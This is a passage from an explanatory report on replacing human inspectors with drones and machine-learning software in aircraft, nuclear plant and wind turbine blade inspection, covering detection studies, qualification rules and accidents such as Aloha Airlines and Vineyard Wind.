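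Boeing has its own system, Automated Damage Detection Software. *Autonomous Inspection* (Ransick, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing and its partner Proxim first used it with drones on the C-17, a military transport, and now offer it for other military and commercial aircraft. Mighty's earlier work at Boeing provides detection figures, though the model tested may differ from the current product. The test was not independent of Boeing, but several results are unflattering, which makes them easier to believe.

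Before testing any AI, Mighty had different people inspect two aircraft, one working at the aircraft in the usual way and the other from drone photographs. Combining their two lists gave 23 defects on the first aircraft and 19 on the second. The totals imply this overlap:

| | Found only at the aircraft | Found both ways | Found only in drone photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First aircraft | 2 | 11 | 10 |
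| Second aircraft | 9 | 7 | 3 |

The drone inspection did far better on the first aircraft and far worse on the second. Photographs helped most on the tail fin and upper fuselage, which are hard to reach even with a lift. Reviewers had trouble recognising missing or badly fitted fasteners and covers in the photographs. Mighty blames the poor second result on a dirty aircraft and reviewers with little training. The results can't establish which method is better, because there were only two aircraft and a different inspector for each method, but they show that either method alone could miss a lot.

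The thesis's main figure for time saved also comes from the second aircraft. The drone inspection took 7.61 labour hours, compared with 23.94 for the usual method, a reduction of 68 percent. But the drone inspection found only 10 of the 19 defects, and the 23.94 hours came from standard times on the task cards instead of a measured inspection.

In the AI test, a model trained on 2,000 inspection images marked the photographs of the first aircraft, and two more inspectors then reviewed them. The model divided each photograph into a grid and coloured the squares where it was moderately or highly confident of damage. It reported 28 findings with high confidence. Mighty counted eight false calls and seven missed defects. By these counts, the model found between 70 and 75 percent of the damage and nearly three in ten of its reports were wrong, though the counts don't quite match the earlier list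 of 23 defects. Dirt and changes in paint colour caused many of the false calls. The training photographs mostly showed aircraft in a single colour, while the test aircraft had several.

The inspectors corrected few of the model's errors. One rejected three of the eight false calls, and the other rejected one. Of the seven defects the model missed, one inspector found two and the other found three. The person who reviewed the same photographs without markings missed only two defects, so the software may have made its users worse at the job. However, only two people tested the software, on one aircraft, and neither had used such software before. Mighty reports that they were unfamiliar with false positives and tended to assume that a marked area must contain something. Training might partly correct this, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

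### How reliably people find cracks in an airliner

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that had made almost 90,000 flights lost about 18 feet of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died, and the pilots landed on Maui. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the airline's maintenance programme had failed to detect serious damage in a lap joint, where rivets hold two overlapping panels of skin together. The adhesive bond in the joint had failed, and fatigue cracks had spread from the rivet holes. A passenger later told investigators about noticing a crack in the fuselage while boarding.

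A good photograph might have shown the crack that the passenger saw, but not failed adhesive between the panels or cracks still under the rivet heads. A drone with an ordinary camera therefore could not have replaced the inspections this joint needed.

Three years after the accident, the FAA set up a centre at Sandia National Laboratories to test inspection methods for ageing aircraft. FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) describes its study of 12 working inspectors from four airlines. Each spent two days at the centre with ten tasks, most of them on a retired Boeing 737 that had made more than 46,000 flights. One task used panels that imitated the 737's lap joints and contained 117 cracks of known length. Another included the inspection of 98 tie clips, small structural parts inside the top of the fuselage, of which 24 had cracks. Results for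 four of the inspectors show how much they differed:

| Inspector | Panel cracks found, of 117 | False calls on panels, of 382 possible | Cracked tie clips found, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 2 | 22 | 3 | 19 |
| No. 4 | 70 | 15 | 21 |
| No. 6 | 73 | 40 | 12 |
| No. 7 | 69 | 2 | 15 |

Inspectors 6 and 7 found nearly the same number of panel cracks, but inspector 6 made 20 times as many false calls. Inspector 2 had the worst detection record on the panels but one of the better ones on the clips. Inspectors often wanted an eddy-current test before deciding, so many of the false calls would have led to a second check rather than a needless repair.

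The length at which inspectors found 90 percent of panel cracks ranged from 0.16 to 0.36 inches (4 to 9 millimetres) for 11 of them and was 0.91 inches (23 millimetres) for inspector 2. These lengths are all far shorter than the 139 millimetres for arm's-length inspectors in the Purdue bridge test, but the panels were easier to search because every crack started at a rivet in a known row. On the aircraft itself, a crack's length barely predicted whether an inspector would find it. The researchers estimated that inspectors had an even chance of finding a 4.5-inch crack, but the 95 percent confidence interval for that length ran from 2 to 72 inches, which is too wide for the estimate to be useful. They concluded that a detection curve makes sense only for one specific kind of task.

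Videos of the panel task showed that inspectors more often failed to notice a crack than misjudged one they had noticed. They located only 44 to 69 percent of the visible signs of cracking. On the aircraft, all 12 reported a frame that had broken in two, but only three reported another clearly visible crack about five inches away. At least one inspector moved on because a repair crew would have to splice the whole frame anyway. Software has an advantage because it keeps searching after it finds a defect.

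The FAA's researchers warned against treating the missed cracks as evidence of a safety problem, because many were smaller than the cracks airlines count on finding when they schedule inspections. Most of the tasks on the aircraft were also in places a drone flying around the exterior cannot see, so the study can't show whether a drone would beat an inspector at finding lightning damage. It does show that "equivalent to a traditional inspection" is a loose standard, because a drone that matched inspector 2 on the panels would find fewer than a third as many cracks as one that matched inspector 7.

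### When software may discard a photograph

Donecle plans to introduce AI in stages. In the first, the software marks possible damage and a technician still reviews the photographs. In the second, it would assess the easy images by itself, perhaps 500 out of 1,000, and remove them from the technician's review. In early 2025, Claybrough expected fully qualified AI to be able to complete inspection tasks around 2028. Airlines have a strong reason to want this because more than 40 percent of American aircraft mechanics are over 60, according to DroneXL.

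Whether discarding images is safe depends on how the technician uses the time saved. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 photographs show damage and a technician reviewing all of them would spot it in 18. If the software wrongly discards one of the 20, the technician must spot damage in 18 of the remaining 19, or almost 95 percent instead of 90, to match that result. That seems achievable with twice as long for each photograph, but a company would have to demonstrate it with real technicians.

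EASA's current position would treat the two stages differently. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if people "fully and independently" verify its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the agency wants the tool to go through qualification that matches the risk. Donecle's second stage would need qualification, since nobody would look at the discarded photographs.

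The first stage may be less safe than it appears. Mighty's inspectors looked at every photograph, but they saw the model's markings before forming their own opinion and usually followed them, which is hard to call independent verification. A technician who examined the plain photograph before seeing the markings would provide a better check, but this would take up some of the time that AI is meant to save. EASA seems aware of the problem, since it warns in its paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and that the person needs training and a workable role.

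The agency's framework does allow AI to replace human judgement. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, it makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight. Discarding photographs would probably count as Level 2. At Level 3, AI works with little or no real-time human intervention. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that explores Level 3 for the first time, including operations with no human user present, and took comments until 12 August. Its 2024 concept paper on Levels 1 and 2 used damage detection in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images as an example, but EASA described that paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance.

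Binding rules will come later. EASA published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025, partly in response to the EU AI Act, and planned a second for 2026 to apply the requirements to individual areas of aviation, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Aviation Week reported that the agency's roadmap puts AI whose decisions people cannot override at 2035 to 2050 or later. Claybrough's date of 2028 may not conflict with this, because software could complete a task card while a technician kept the power to overrule it.

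## Nuclear plant components tested by ultrasound and eddy current

Nuclear plants have used software to read some of their inspection data since the early 1980s. For one kind of test, American industry guidelines have allowed software to replace human analysts. Drone makers want software to decide which aircraft photographs nobody needs to look at, and nuclear plants took a similar step well over a decade ago.

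Inspectors of these parts work mostly from recorded signals. A machine moves a probe through a tube or along a weld, and an analyst studies the recording on a screen, sometimes far from the plant. The case for keeping a person therefore depends on how well people read signals and check the software's results, whereas for façades it depends on touch.

### How the two tests work

In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core flows through thousands of thin metal tubes in a steam generator and boils a separate supply of water around them. A cracked tube can let radioactive water escape into the steam side. Plants check the tubes by eddy-current testing, which has four steps:

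1. A machine pulls a coil carrying alternating current through the tube.
2. The coil's changing magnetic field drives small circular currents, called eddy currents, in the tube wall.
3. A crack or thin spot forces these currents onto a different path, which changes the voltage across the coil.
4. The equipment records the size of that change and its timing relative to the driving current. An analyst uses the timing to estimate how deep the flaw is and which side of the wall it starts from.

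The frequency determines how far into the metal the test reaches. Eddy currents fall to 37 percent of their surface strength at a depth of

δ = √(ρ / πfμ),

where *ρ* is the metal's electrical resistivity, *μ* its magnetic permeability and *f* the frequency. For a nickel alloy common in these tubes, that depth is about 0.8 millimetres at 400 kilohertz and 1.6 at 100 kilohertz. The tube wall may be only 1.3 millimetres thick. Analysts combine several frequencies to cancel the signal from a steel support plate around the tube, which could otherwise hide a flaw. The standard coil, called a bobbin probe, drives currents around the tube, so a crack that runs in the same direction barely disturbs them. Plants use rotating or multi-coil probes to find those.

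Inspectors test welds with ultrasound. A probe sends a short pulse of high-frequency sound into the metal at an angle, and a crack reflects part of it back. If the echo returns after 20 microseconds and the sound travels at 3,200 metres per second, the round trip is 64 millimetres, so the reflector is 32 millimetres away along the beam. The coarse grains in some stainless steel welds also scatter sound, so even undamaged metal produces echoes. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2019) explains that an analyst has to recognise a pattern in these welds, because the strength of an echo is not enough to identify a crack.

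### Four miles of data

The steel lid of a pressurised water reactor has 60 to 80 openings for the tubes through which operators control the reaction. An analyst inspecting them all reads the equivalent of four miles of ultrasonic data, according to *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), an article in the journal of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a power industry research body. The signals that deserve a closer look take up about a quarter of an inch of that, or one part in a million.

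A study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that reading the data from one opening takes about 90 minutes. A whole lid would take 90 to 120 hours. The reactor stays shut during the inspection, so analysts work in shifts around the clock. Thiago Seuaciuc-Osorio, a technical leader at EPRI, told the journal that it matters whether analysts are at the start or the end of a shift, because it is hard for anyone to concentrate for hours. The number of qualified inspectors is also falling, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation*.

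### Two analysts and a third to settle differences

Steam generator tube inspections usually guard against a tired or careless analyst by having a primary and a secondary analyst read the same data without seeing each other's results. A resolution analyst settles any differences. One set of inspection requirements in the NRC's files calls for "dual independent analyses" and a method for resolving disagreements. The NRC used the same arrangement when it measured how well people read eddy-current data, with eleven teams of three analysts reading signals from a mock-up with hundreds of flaws.

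The two analysts have similar training and read the same recording, so if one misses a faint signal, the other probably will too. If each misses 20 percent of flaws, both will therefore probably miss more than the 4 percent expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The resolution analyst can't help with flaws that both miss, because the two analysts don't disagree about them.

Reading the data more carefully also can't recover what the probe failed to record or what the analysis procedure required people to ignore. At the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, the operator found tube flaws during an unusually thorough examination to trace a leak. The regulator said the operator had found them "fortuitously" and urged other plants to review their bobbin-probe procedures and analyst training, according to Modern Power Systems' *NRC urges review of bobbin coil data*.

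### When software may replace the analysts

US nuclear plants' rules for reading data from steam generator tubes come largely from industry. All US utilities have adopted a common framework for managing steam generators, and EPRI's guidelines provide the details (EPRI, 2025). Industry representatives told the NRC that a standard change to plants' technical specifications had brought the guidelines into regulation.

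NRC's *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data*, a study that Argonne National Laboratory completed in 2012 and the regulator published in 2016, describes an earlier edition of those guidelines, Revision 7. Plants could use software in place of the primary analyst, the secondary analyst or both, on these terms:

- The software had to show a probability of detection of at least 80 percent, with 90 percent confidence, for every category of flaw in a database that EPRI maintains.
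- It then had to pass a second test with signals typical of the particular plant.
- If software replaced both analysts, the two programs had to use different kinds of algorithm.
- EPRI recommended that at least one human team review how the programs had characterised the signals.

The 80 percent requirement is modest. By a simple count, a program could meet it in one category if it found 11 of 11 flaws, or 17 of 18. False calls did not affect the first test's result, though a plant could consider them in the second.

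The recommended review also has the usual weakness of having people verify automated results, because a person may never look at the data from a tube in which both programs found nothing. The guidelines relied on the second program to catch flaws that the first missed.

Zetec (2016), which sells automated analysis software, cited a 2015 EPRI survey in which more than 95 percent of plants used such software for the second reading. Framatome's *AIDA Integrated Data Analysis Platform* (2025) advertises "fully automatic" analysis for three types of probe, and Framatome's *Steam Generator Services* (2025) lists the EPRI qualification for all three. Neither company's material shows how many plants now run without a human reading all the data.

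EPRI finished Revision 9 of the guidelines in 2025. Cothron (2025), a programme manager at EPRI, sent the NRC a copy and asked it to withhold the document from the public because it is licensed and copyrighted. Plants and the regulator can read the current conditions for replacing an analyst, but the public can't check whether human review is now a requirement or still a recommendation.

Argonne tested one of Zetec's programs on a mock-up of 400 tubes. Along most of the tube length, the software found as many flaws as human teams had in an earlier exercise, or more, if the researchers accepted more false calls. It did worse near the thick plate that holds the tube ends, where it wrongly reported flaws in over 30 percent of undamaged sections.

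The software could also miss a flaw for reasons that have little to do with signal analysis. The program applies different settings to different stretches of tube, using the support plates as landmarks. If it mislabels a landmark, or if there is a gap between two stretches, it may apply the wrong test to a flaw or skip the flaw. It also relies on thresholds and rules written for known kinds of damage. According to the NRC study's foreword, using software in place of people could make new kinds of damage harder to detect.

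Ultrasonic weld inspections are less automated than eddy current inspections. In the United States, they follow Section XI of a code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Current research focuses on helping analysts rather than replacing them. The NRC is funding studies of machine learning to give it a technical basis for judging proposed code changes and plants' requests to depart from the code.

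### Qualification by blind test

Nuclear inspection rules come closer to a performance standard than any rule for façades, track or bridges. The qualification document *PBM2* quotes a Swedish regulation that requires plants to inspect their most important components with systems "qualified to reliably detect, characterise and size defects". In a blind test, candidates must find flaws in test pieces without knowing their number or location.

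The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), an industry group, publishes the general method that European plants use. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) combines practical trials with a technical justification, a written case that the inspection can find the flaws it is meant to find. In a conventional qualification, an open trial on known flaws tests the equipment and procedure, and a blind trial tests the analysts.

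Test pieces are expensive, so they contain few flaws, and examiners choose mostly difficult ones. Engineers use physical reasoning for the flaws that the test pieces don't include. If a probe can detect a small, badly angled crack on the far side of a weld, they can argue that it will detect a larger one facing the beam.

That argument is much weaker for a neural network, because nobody can work out from physics which features of a signal it has learned to use. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) therefore expects developers to rely more on experiments. It distinguishes four uses:

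| How the plant uses the model | Who reads all the data | What the qualification should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Model checks a person's finished analysis | Person and model | Needed if the model's results could influence the person |
| Model marks suspicious areas while the person reads | Person and model | Needed, because the marks influence the person |
| Person reads only the areas the model flags | Model | Detection and position, plus anything else the model judges |
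| Model works alone | Model | Detection, position, type and size |

ENIQ concludes that a model needs qualification in every case. EASA may exempt aviation tools whose output people verify independently, but ENIQ doubts that analysts will stay independent once they can see a model's results. In Mighty's test, aircraft inspectors left most of the software's errors uncorrected, which supports ENIQ's stricter view.

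### Training data, frozen models and unfamiliar flaws

ENIQ asks developers to show that the training data represent the flaws and undamaged metal the model will encounter. Real flaws are scarce, so developers may add simulated or altered signals if they explain how they made them. The final test must use data not used in training. ENIQ also recommends a single blind trial for machine learning instead of the usual open and blind trials, which keeps the trial independent of the model's development.

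Examiners should also reconsider which flaws they treat as hard, because a crack that any analyst would recognise may be among the hardest for a model trained on few similar cracks.

Developers must also freeze a model, which means stopping its learning before the test and changing nothing after it passes. If a model went on learning in the field, "qualification would be impossible", Seuaciuc-Osorio told EPRI Journal. A guide by the standards organisation ASTM (2021) to software for reading X-ray images likewise covers only programs with fixed code and parameters. Developers can still make improvements using a method ENIQ describes, in which a second copy of the model learns from new inspections but nobody uses its results until it has passed its own qualification.

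A frozen model is more consistent than a human analyst, but it also repeats its mistakes. If an analyst misses a faint crack at the end of a night shift, a colleague who reads the same data in the morning may find it. If the model misses the crack, it will miss it again each time it is run, until the crack grows or the recording changes.

A model can miss flaws that differ from those it was trained on. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory trained a network on a steel plate with four saw cuts and tested it on a section of pipe with three fatigue cracks. The network identified none of the 128 flawed samples. Its overall accuracy was still 73 percent because it correctly classified all 352 undamaged samples.

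Networks trained on the same plate did much better on another section of pipe, which contained saw cuts as well as fatigue cracks. One recognised 262 of 270 flawed samples and flagged no undamaged ones. Another recognised 268 of 269 flawed samples but also flagged 183 of 327 undamaged ones. It probably helped that the flaws resembled those in the training plate, though the pipes differed in other ways too.

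The first of these results undermines one of ENIQ's suggested safeguards. Far more of the inspected metal is undamaged than flawed, so ENIQ expects a rise in false calls to be the first sign that a model is processing unfamiliar data, and advises plants to watch for one. The network that missed every crack made no false calls. A sudden rise is still worth investigating, but a low rate doesn't show that the model is working.

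### Neural networks compared with inspectors

Virkkunen and colleagues published what they believed was the first direct comparison between inspectors and a neural network on ultrasonic data. They scanned a stainless steel pipe weld with three artificially grown fatigue cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 millimetres deep. Software then extracted the crack signals, altered them and placed these "virtual flaws" elsewhere in the scan, producing 20,000 training images.

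The test used 200 new images, 86 of them with cracks. The network found every crack, the smallest about 0.9 millimetres, and made no false calls. Three experienced inspectors read the same images. The crack size they could find 90 percent of the time ranged from 2.7 to 5.6 millimetres.

Virkkunen and colleagues call this "superhuman performance", which holds only for this narrow test. All 86 cracked images came from the same three cracks as the training images, so the network mainly had to recognise altered versions of signals it had already seen. The inspectors could also practise on similar data, but a network can learn thousands of examples far more thoroughly than a person. Virkkunen and colleagues acknowledge that three cracks are too few (an ASTM standard for measuring detection calls for 30) and that they would not expect the network to work on cracks in general.

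The Pacific Northwest researchers tested a commercial model on a harder task. The model came from Trueflaw, the Finnish company that had supplied the virtual flaws and the first network for the 2019 study. The researchers scanned mock-ups of welds that join two different metals, most of them with fatigue cracks, and a senior inspector compared each of the model's reports with the known flaws. A version from April 2025 found 92.5 percent of the flaws and missed three, which implies there were 40. Its published precision was 0.44, so fewer than half of its reports were correct, with about 47 false calls alongside 37 detections.

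| Test | Flawed samples | Found | False calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virkkunen and colleagues, 2019 | 86 images made from 3 cracks | 86 | 0 in 114 undamaged images |
| Elen and colleagues, commercial model, April 2025 | About 40 flaws | 37 | About 47 |
| Elen and colleagues, network trained on saw cuts | 128 samples from 3 cracks | 0 | 0 in 352 undamaged samples |

Elen reports in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that a newer version of the commercial model, which arrived that summer, found every flaw but made more false calls. In a few months, one update had changed both the detection rate and the false-call rate, which is a good reason to requalify every version. The conditions were also favourable to the model, because the laboratory had collected its data by the same procedure used for the model's training data. No inspectors read the same scans,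 so the test doesn't show whether people would have done better.

### The Ringhals inspections

The first AI to read data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection went into use on 3 June 2025 at the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden, according to ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*. Trueflaw and EPRI developed it to inspect the openings in reactor lids, and the Swedish Qualification Centre approved it. EPRI had tried the system at its members' plants in 2022 and 2023, separately from the official inspections, so a mistake could not affect a reactor.

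The developers trained the model on data from cancelled or decommissioned components, with virtual flaws added. In the trials, it flagged an average of 3 percent of the data. At that rate, an analyst would read about 630 feet of signals for one reactor lid instead of four miles.

The plant's owner, Vattenfall, chose an ambitious arrangement in which the model screened all the data before any analyst saw it. In the blind test, the model first had to find every flaw by itself. Analysts then took their own part of the test with the model's results and access to the full data. Leif Esp of EPRI told the journal that everyone passed.

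At the first of two outages, the analysts didn't trust the model and read everything themselves. Within several days they were confident it was missing nothing, and at the second outage Vattenfall relied on it from the start. According to EPRI, this reduced the total examination time.

Those days of double-checking are weaker evidence than they seem, because flaws in reactor lids are rare and EPRI's account doesn't include the number at Ringhals. If there were none, a model that couldn't detect any flaws would also have agreed with the analysts. The blind test is better evidence because the examiners knew where the flaws were, but its strength depends on the number of flaws, which the public accounts also leave out.

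The analysts can still open any part of the recording, but they no longer have to review all of it. Ringhals has therefore moved to the third use in ENIQ's table, in which analysts rely on the model for the areas it doesn't flag. Esp himself called Vattenfall's choice "kind of an aggressive first step".

### Whether a passed test is enough

If software passes the same blind test as an analyst and finds more flaws, a rule that requires the analyst is hard to justify. EPRI already accepted much of this reasoning in its guidelines for steam generator tubes. A frozen model's performance also doesn't vary from day to day.

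The main objection is that dangerous flaws are too rare to test on. Suppose a model finds every flaw in a blind test. The lowest true detection rate consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, depends on the number of flaws:

| Flaws in the test, all found | Detection rate supported |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A plant could hardly build test pieces with 299 separate cracks for every type of component. Virtual flaws add images, but variants of one crack are not independent tests. On the most pessimistic count, the perfect 2019 score came from three flaws, which supports a detection rate of only 37 percent.

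According to *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026), two flaws of equal size can have very different chances of detection because of their position or orientation, and an ordinary detection curve averages over these differences. The paper proposes putting simulated flaws into images to test both the algorithms that screen them and the people who make the final decision. This could cover many more combinations of size, position and orientation at little cost, but it would still leave out any form of damage that nobody has thought to simulate.

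These objections apply to people too. Analysts qualify on the same small sets of known flaws, and passing says little about how they would handle something new. The case for keeping them depends on the further claim that people notice unfamiliar signals that software ignores. There is some reason to believe this. The NRC study points out that conventional eddy-current software reports only signals above a minimum strength, while an analyst can report anything that looks like a flaw. But a tired analyst looking for a quarter of an inch in four miles may not notice an odd signal either. Examiners could test the claim by hiding unfamiliar simulated signals in a blind test and comparing how many the analysts and the software report.

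According to EPRI Journal, regulators currently support uses of automated analysis that keep an analyst involved, and analysis with no human review would need much more evidence and changes to the rules. A signature also makes a person responsible for the result, which no detection test can do. The *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* from Lloyd's Register, a ship and offshore classification company, leaves that responsibility with people even when AI does part of the work.

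An analyst who reviews only flagged signals won't find unfamiliar damage that the software fails to flag. To look for it, an analyst could read a random sample of the data that the software passed as clean. Suppose a new kind of corrosion affects 20 tubes in a steam generator and the software flags none of them. If the analyst reads one tube in ten, the chance of including at least one affected tube is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. The analyst would still have to recognise the signal, and, as with scaffold drops on a façade, the sample would probably miss a single isolated flaw. But reading the sample would take a tenth of the time needed to read every tube, which might also make it easier to stay attentive.

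## Wind turbine blades, where AI inspection has no dedicated rule

Wind turbine owners largely decide how to inspect their blades. No regulation mandated any blade maintenance practice in October 2020, according to EPRI's *A White Paper on Wind Turbine Blade Defect and Damage Categorization*, which the certification company DNV GL (now DNV) prepared from an industry survey. Drones were already the usual way to inspect the outside of a blade, and software now helps search the photographs. People still have a role because someone has to decide whether a crack justifies stopping a turbine and who pays for the repair. Private contracts mostly determine who that person is and what they check.

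### The standards that do exist

The title of Windtech International's November 2026 trade article, *Blade Inspection Runs on AI but No Rule Book Exists Yet*, accurately describes AI inspection but is too broad for blades in general. Two standards, IEC 61400-5 and DNV-ST-0376, cover blade design and manufacture, according to DNV's *Enhanced reliability for rotor blades*. DNV-ST-0376 also sets requirements for turbines that need certification, in which an outside body checks a product against a standard. Twenty-six companies helped revise DNV-ST-0376, adding the concept of damage tolerance and more on how manufacturing quality affects reliability, according to Offshore's *DNV-led JIP revises blade standard for larger wind turbines*.

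These standards mainly concern the blade before it enters service. A separate standard, IEC 61400-24, covers lightning protection. The software vendor Fluix lists a visual check at least once a year under that standard. For offshore wind farms in the United States, a federal rule reproduced in PocketLaw's *How must I conduct self-inspections?* requires an annual inspection plan, but the owner chooses the "type, extent, and frequency" of the inspections. An owner could propose drones and AI in the plan without a waiver.

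There is still no standard for judging the AI itself. In *Wind turbine blade damage detection using artificial intelligence (Blade-AI)*, DNV announced a joint project with industry to develop a standard way of evaluating AI-assisted drone inspections, but it does not appear to have produced one.

### From photograph to repair

An inspection usually starts with a drone that flies itself around the turbine. ENR described one British system whose flight took about 20 minutes while the operator watched a progress bar. Owners normally have to stop the turbine first, but *An autonomous drone inspects spinning wind turbine blades off Denmark* (Perreira, 2026) describes a demonstration of a drone inspecting blades as they turned.

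Software then marks possible damage and may sort it by type, such as cracks or erosion. Each finding then gets a severity grade, often from 1 to 5. ONYX Insight, which sells turbine monitoring, presents machine learning as an aid to the people who review thousands of photographs. Those reviewers may work for the drone company, the manufacturer, a repair firm, the owner or a consultancy, and EPRI warns that they have "varying experience, knowledge, and motives". Under the *Blade Repair Standard* (2025), a training standard for technicians, trainees should be able to find and grade damage independently. But reviewers don't generally need a licence like the one New York requires of façade inspectors.

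Finally, the owner decides whether and when to repair the blade, weighing the grade against the season, access, crew availability and the cost of stopping the turbine. In EPRI's survey, almost all respondents inspected the outside of their blades at least every three years, and more than half did so annually. Only about a quarter inspected the inside every year, and at least half had no regular schedule for doing so.

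Little independent evidence shows how well the software detects damage. A tool from Loughborough University, developed with support from a software company, recognised and classified defects with 85 percent accuracy on 223 new images, GlobalSpec reported. The wind farm owner Boralex and its vendor SkyVisor later published a trial of 49 inspections, in which AI classified defects with 95 percent accuracy and found 60 more critical defects than manual methods, according to Windtech International. The 95 percent figure leaves out missed defects, and some of the 60 extra finds could be false alarms.

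Vendors still promote a role for human experts. In *AI-Assisted Blade Experts Achieve Best Damage Detection Performance*, Lind, Simpson and Hemus, three employees of the drone company Perceptual Robotics, argue for experts working with AI, a combination their company sells. The wind industry has no equivalent of the blind tests that nuclear plants use to check such claims.

### Little agreement on severity

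EPRI's survey gave 112 people from across the industry photographs of blade damage and asked them to grade each example from 1 to 5. They rarely agreed on one grade. Most often the answers split between two grades, and sometimes three. Agreement was especially poor for lightning damage and manufacturing defects. EPRI recommends treating a grade as uncertain by one category, which can change what the owner does, as its proposed scale shows:

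| Grade | Condition of the blade | May the turbine run? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within normal tolerances | Yes | None needed |
| 2 | Minor or cosmetic damage | Yes | If worth the cost |
| 3 | Minor to moderate structural damage | Yes, with monitoring | Depends on the risk |
| 4 | Significant structural damage | Only after an engineering evaluation | Within months |
| 5 | High risk of imminent failure | No | Repair or replace before restarting |

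If one reviewer gives a crack a 4 and another gives it a 5, the first may let the turbine run for months while the second would stop it immediately. The survey is six years old, and it may exaggerate the problem because respondents had only a photograph and limited information, whereas a real reviewer can ask for more images or the blade's history. But the industry still lacks a common scale. The *Blade Repair Standard* (2026) teaches grades from 1 to 5 but tells trainees to consult each manufacturer's categories. The host of The Uptime Wind Energy Podcast has come across a "category 5.9".

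Grades also affect who pays. A warranty may cover damage only above a certain category, so as the warranty nears its end, a high grade benefits the owner and a low one benefits the manufacturer. EPRI reports that the parties may dispute grades for this reason. AI could grade more consistently than a group of reviewers, but developers have to train it on people's grades, and a model trained on one manufacturer's grades would reproduce that manufacturer's judgments about which damage is serious.

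### The blade that broke at Vineyard Wind

On 13 July 2024, a 107-metre blade broke at Vineyard Wind, an offshore wind farm then under construction near Nantucket, Massachusetts. Fibreglass and foam washed ashore, and the island's beaches closed. According to WBUR (2024), Scott Strazik, chief executive of the manufacturer, GE Vernova, blamed a manufacturing error at its factory in Gaspé, Quebec, eleven days later. He said the company should have identified the error "through the inspection or quality assurance process". The company described the fault as "insufficient bonding" and said there was no sign of a design flaw.

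Workers build a turbine blade by gluing two long shells together at the edges and to internal walls called shear webs. If there is too little glue, or if it leaves gaps, the parts can separate under load. The glue lies between the parts, so a photograph of the painted surface cannot show how wide the bond is or whether glue fills the joint. A drone might photograph the edge of the blade once it starts to open, but EPRI's scale already puts that damage at grade 4 or 5.

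Ultrasound can find missing adhesive because sound echoes differently where there is none. Federal regulators later set limits for the adhesive's width and fill, all of which apply to ultrasound results. For visual examination, the blade only has to meet the factory's ordinary acceptance criteria.

GE Vernova promised to reinspect all 150 blades from the factory, according to ABC News' *Company says manufacturing problem was behind wind turbine blade breaking off Nantucket*. By December 2024, a re-examination of manufacturing data had identified "additional blades with insufficient bonding", according to a Vineyard Wind document reported by The New Bedford Light. The data probably included ultrasound images, since regulators later focused on them. If so, the factory already had evidence of the defects and had missed or ignored it in its first review.

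In a 2026 lawsuit, Vineyard Wind's lawyers claimed that GE Vernova's analysis had found inadequate bonding in 68 of the 72 installed blades, according to Riviera (2026). If that is right, the defect was so common that an outside expert who checked two of those blades at random would have had a 99.8 percent chance of picking at least one bad one:

1 − (4/72 × 3/71) ≈ 0.998.

The expert would still have had to recognise the fault in the scans. But because the defect was so widespread, even a small independent check could have stopped the blades from leaving the factory.

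Independence may also have mattered because executives at the plant may have asked employees to falsify quality data, as Radio Gaspésie reported, citing anonymous sources. Nobody has publicly proved this. If it happened, better detection software inside the factory would have helped only if someone outside could see its results. GE Vernova now promotes robots and AI for inspecting blades before they leave its factories, which could reduce misreadings but would not by itself prevent falsification.

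### What the federal government ordered

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the offshore energy regulator, first suspended work two days after the failure. Its *Suspension Order* (2024), issued in August, barred the wind farm from producing power or installing blades and required an analysis of the cause. BSEE could do this without a rule about blade inspection because it could suspend any activity that posed an imminent threat of serious harm.

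BSEE lifted the suspension on 17 January 2025. The same day its sister agency, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), approved a revised plan that required Vineyard Wind to remove every installed blade made at Gaspé. New blades would come from a factory in Cherbourg, France, on these conditions:

- At least two certified experts must evaluate ultrasound scans of the full length of each blade and sign their results. At least one must be independent of the factory.
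- Inspectors must examine each blade visually, outside and in all accessible parts inside, before it leaves the factory. They must check it again after transport.
- An independent verification agent must witness manufacturing, including the gluing and closing of the blades, and report to BSEE every two weeks.
- Within six months of installation, the owner must inspect the outside by drone or with a person on ropes.
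- If the blade-monitoring system shuts a turbine down, the owner must notify BSEE within two hours and confirm within 24 hours whether the alarm was false. After a real alarm, the turbine stays off until the owner shows that the blade is safe.

BOEM allowed either drones or people to inspect the surface but required people to read the ultrasound scans and sign for the results. That division is sensible for this failure. Having two readers resembles the practice for steam generator tubes in nuclear plants, but here one reader must also come from outside the factory. The 24-hour deadline for checking an alarm is stricter than the railroad waiver, which sets no fixed time for reviewing the data.

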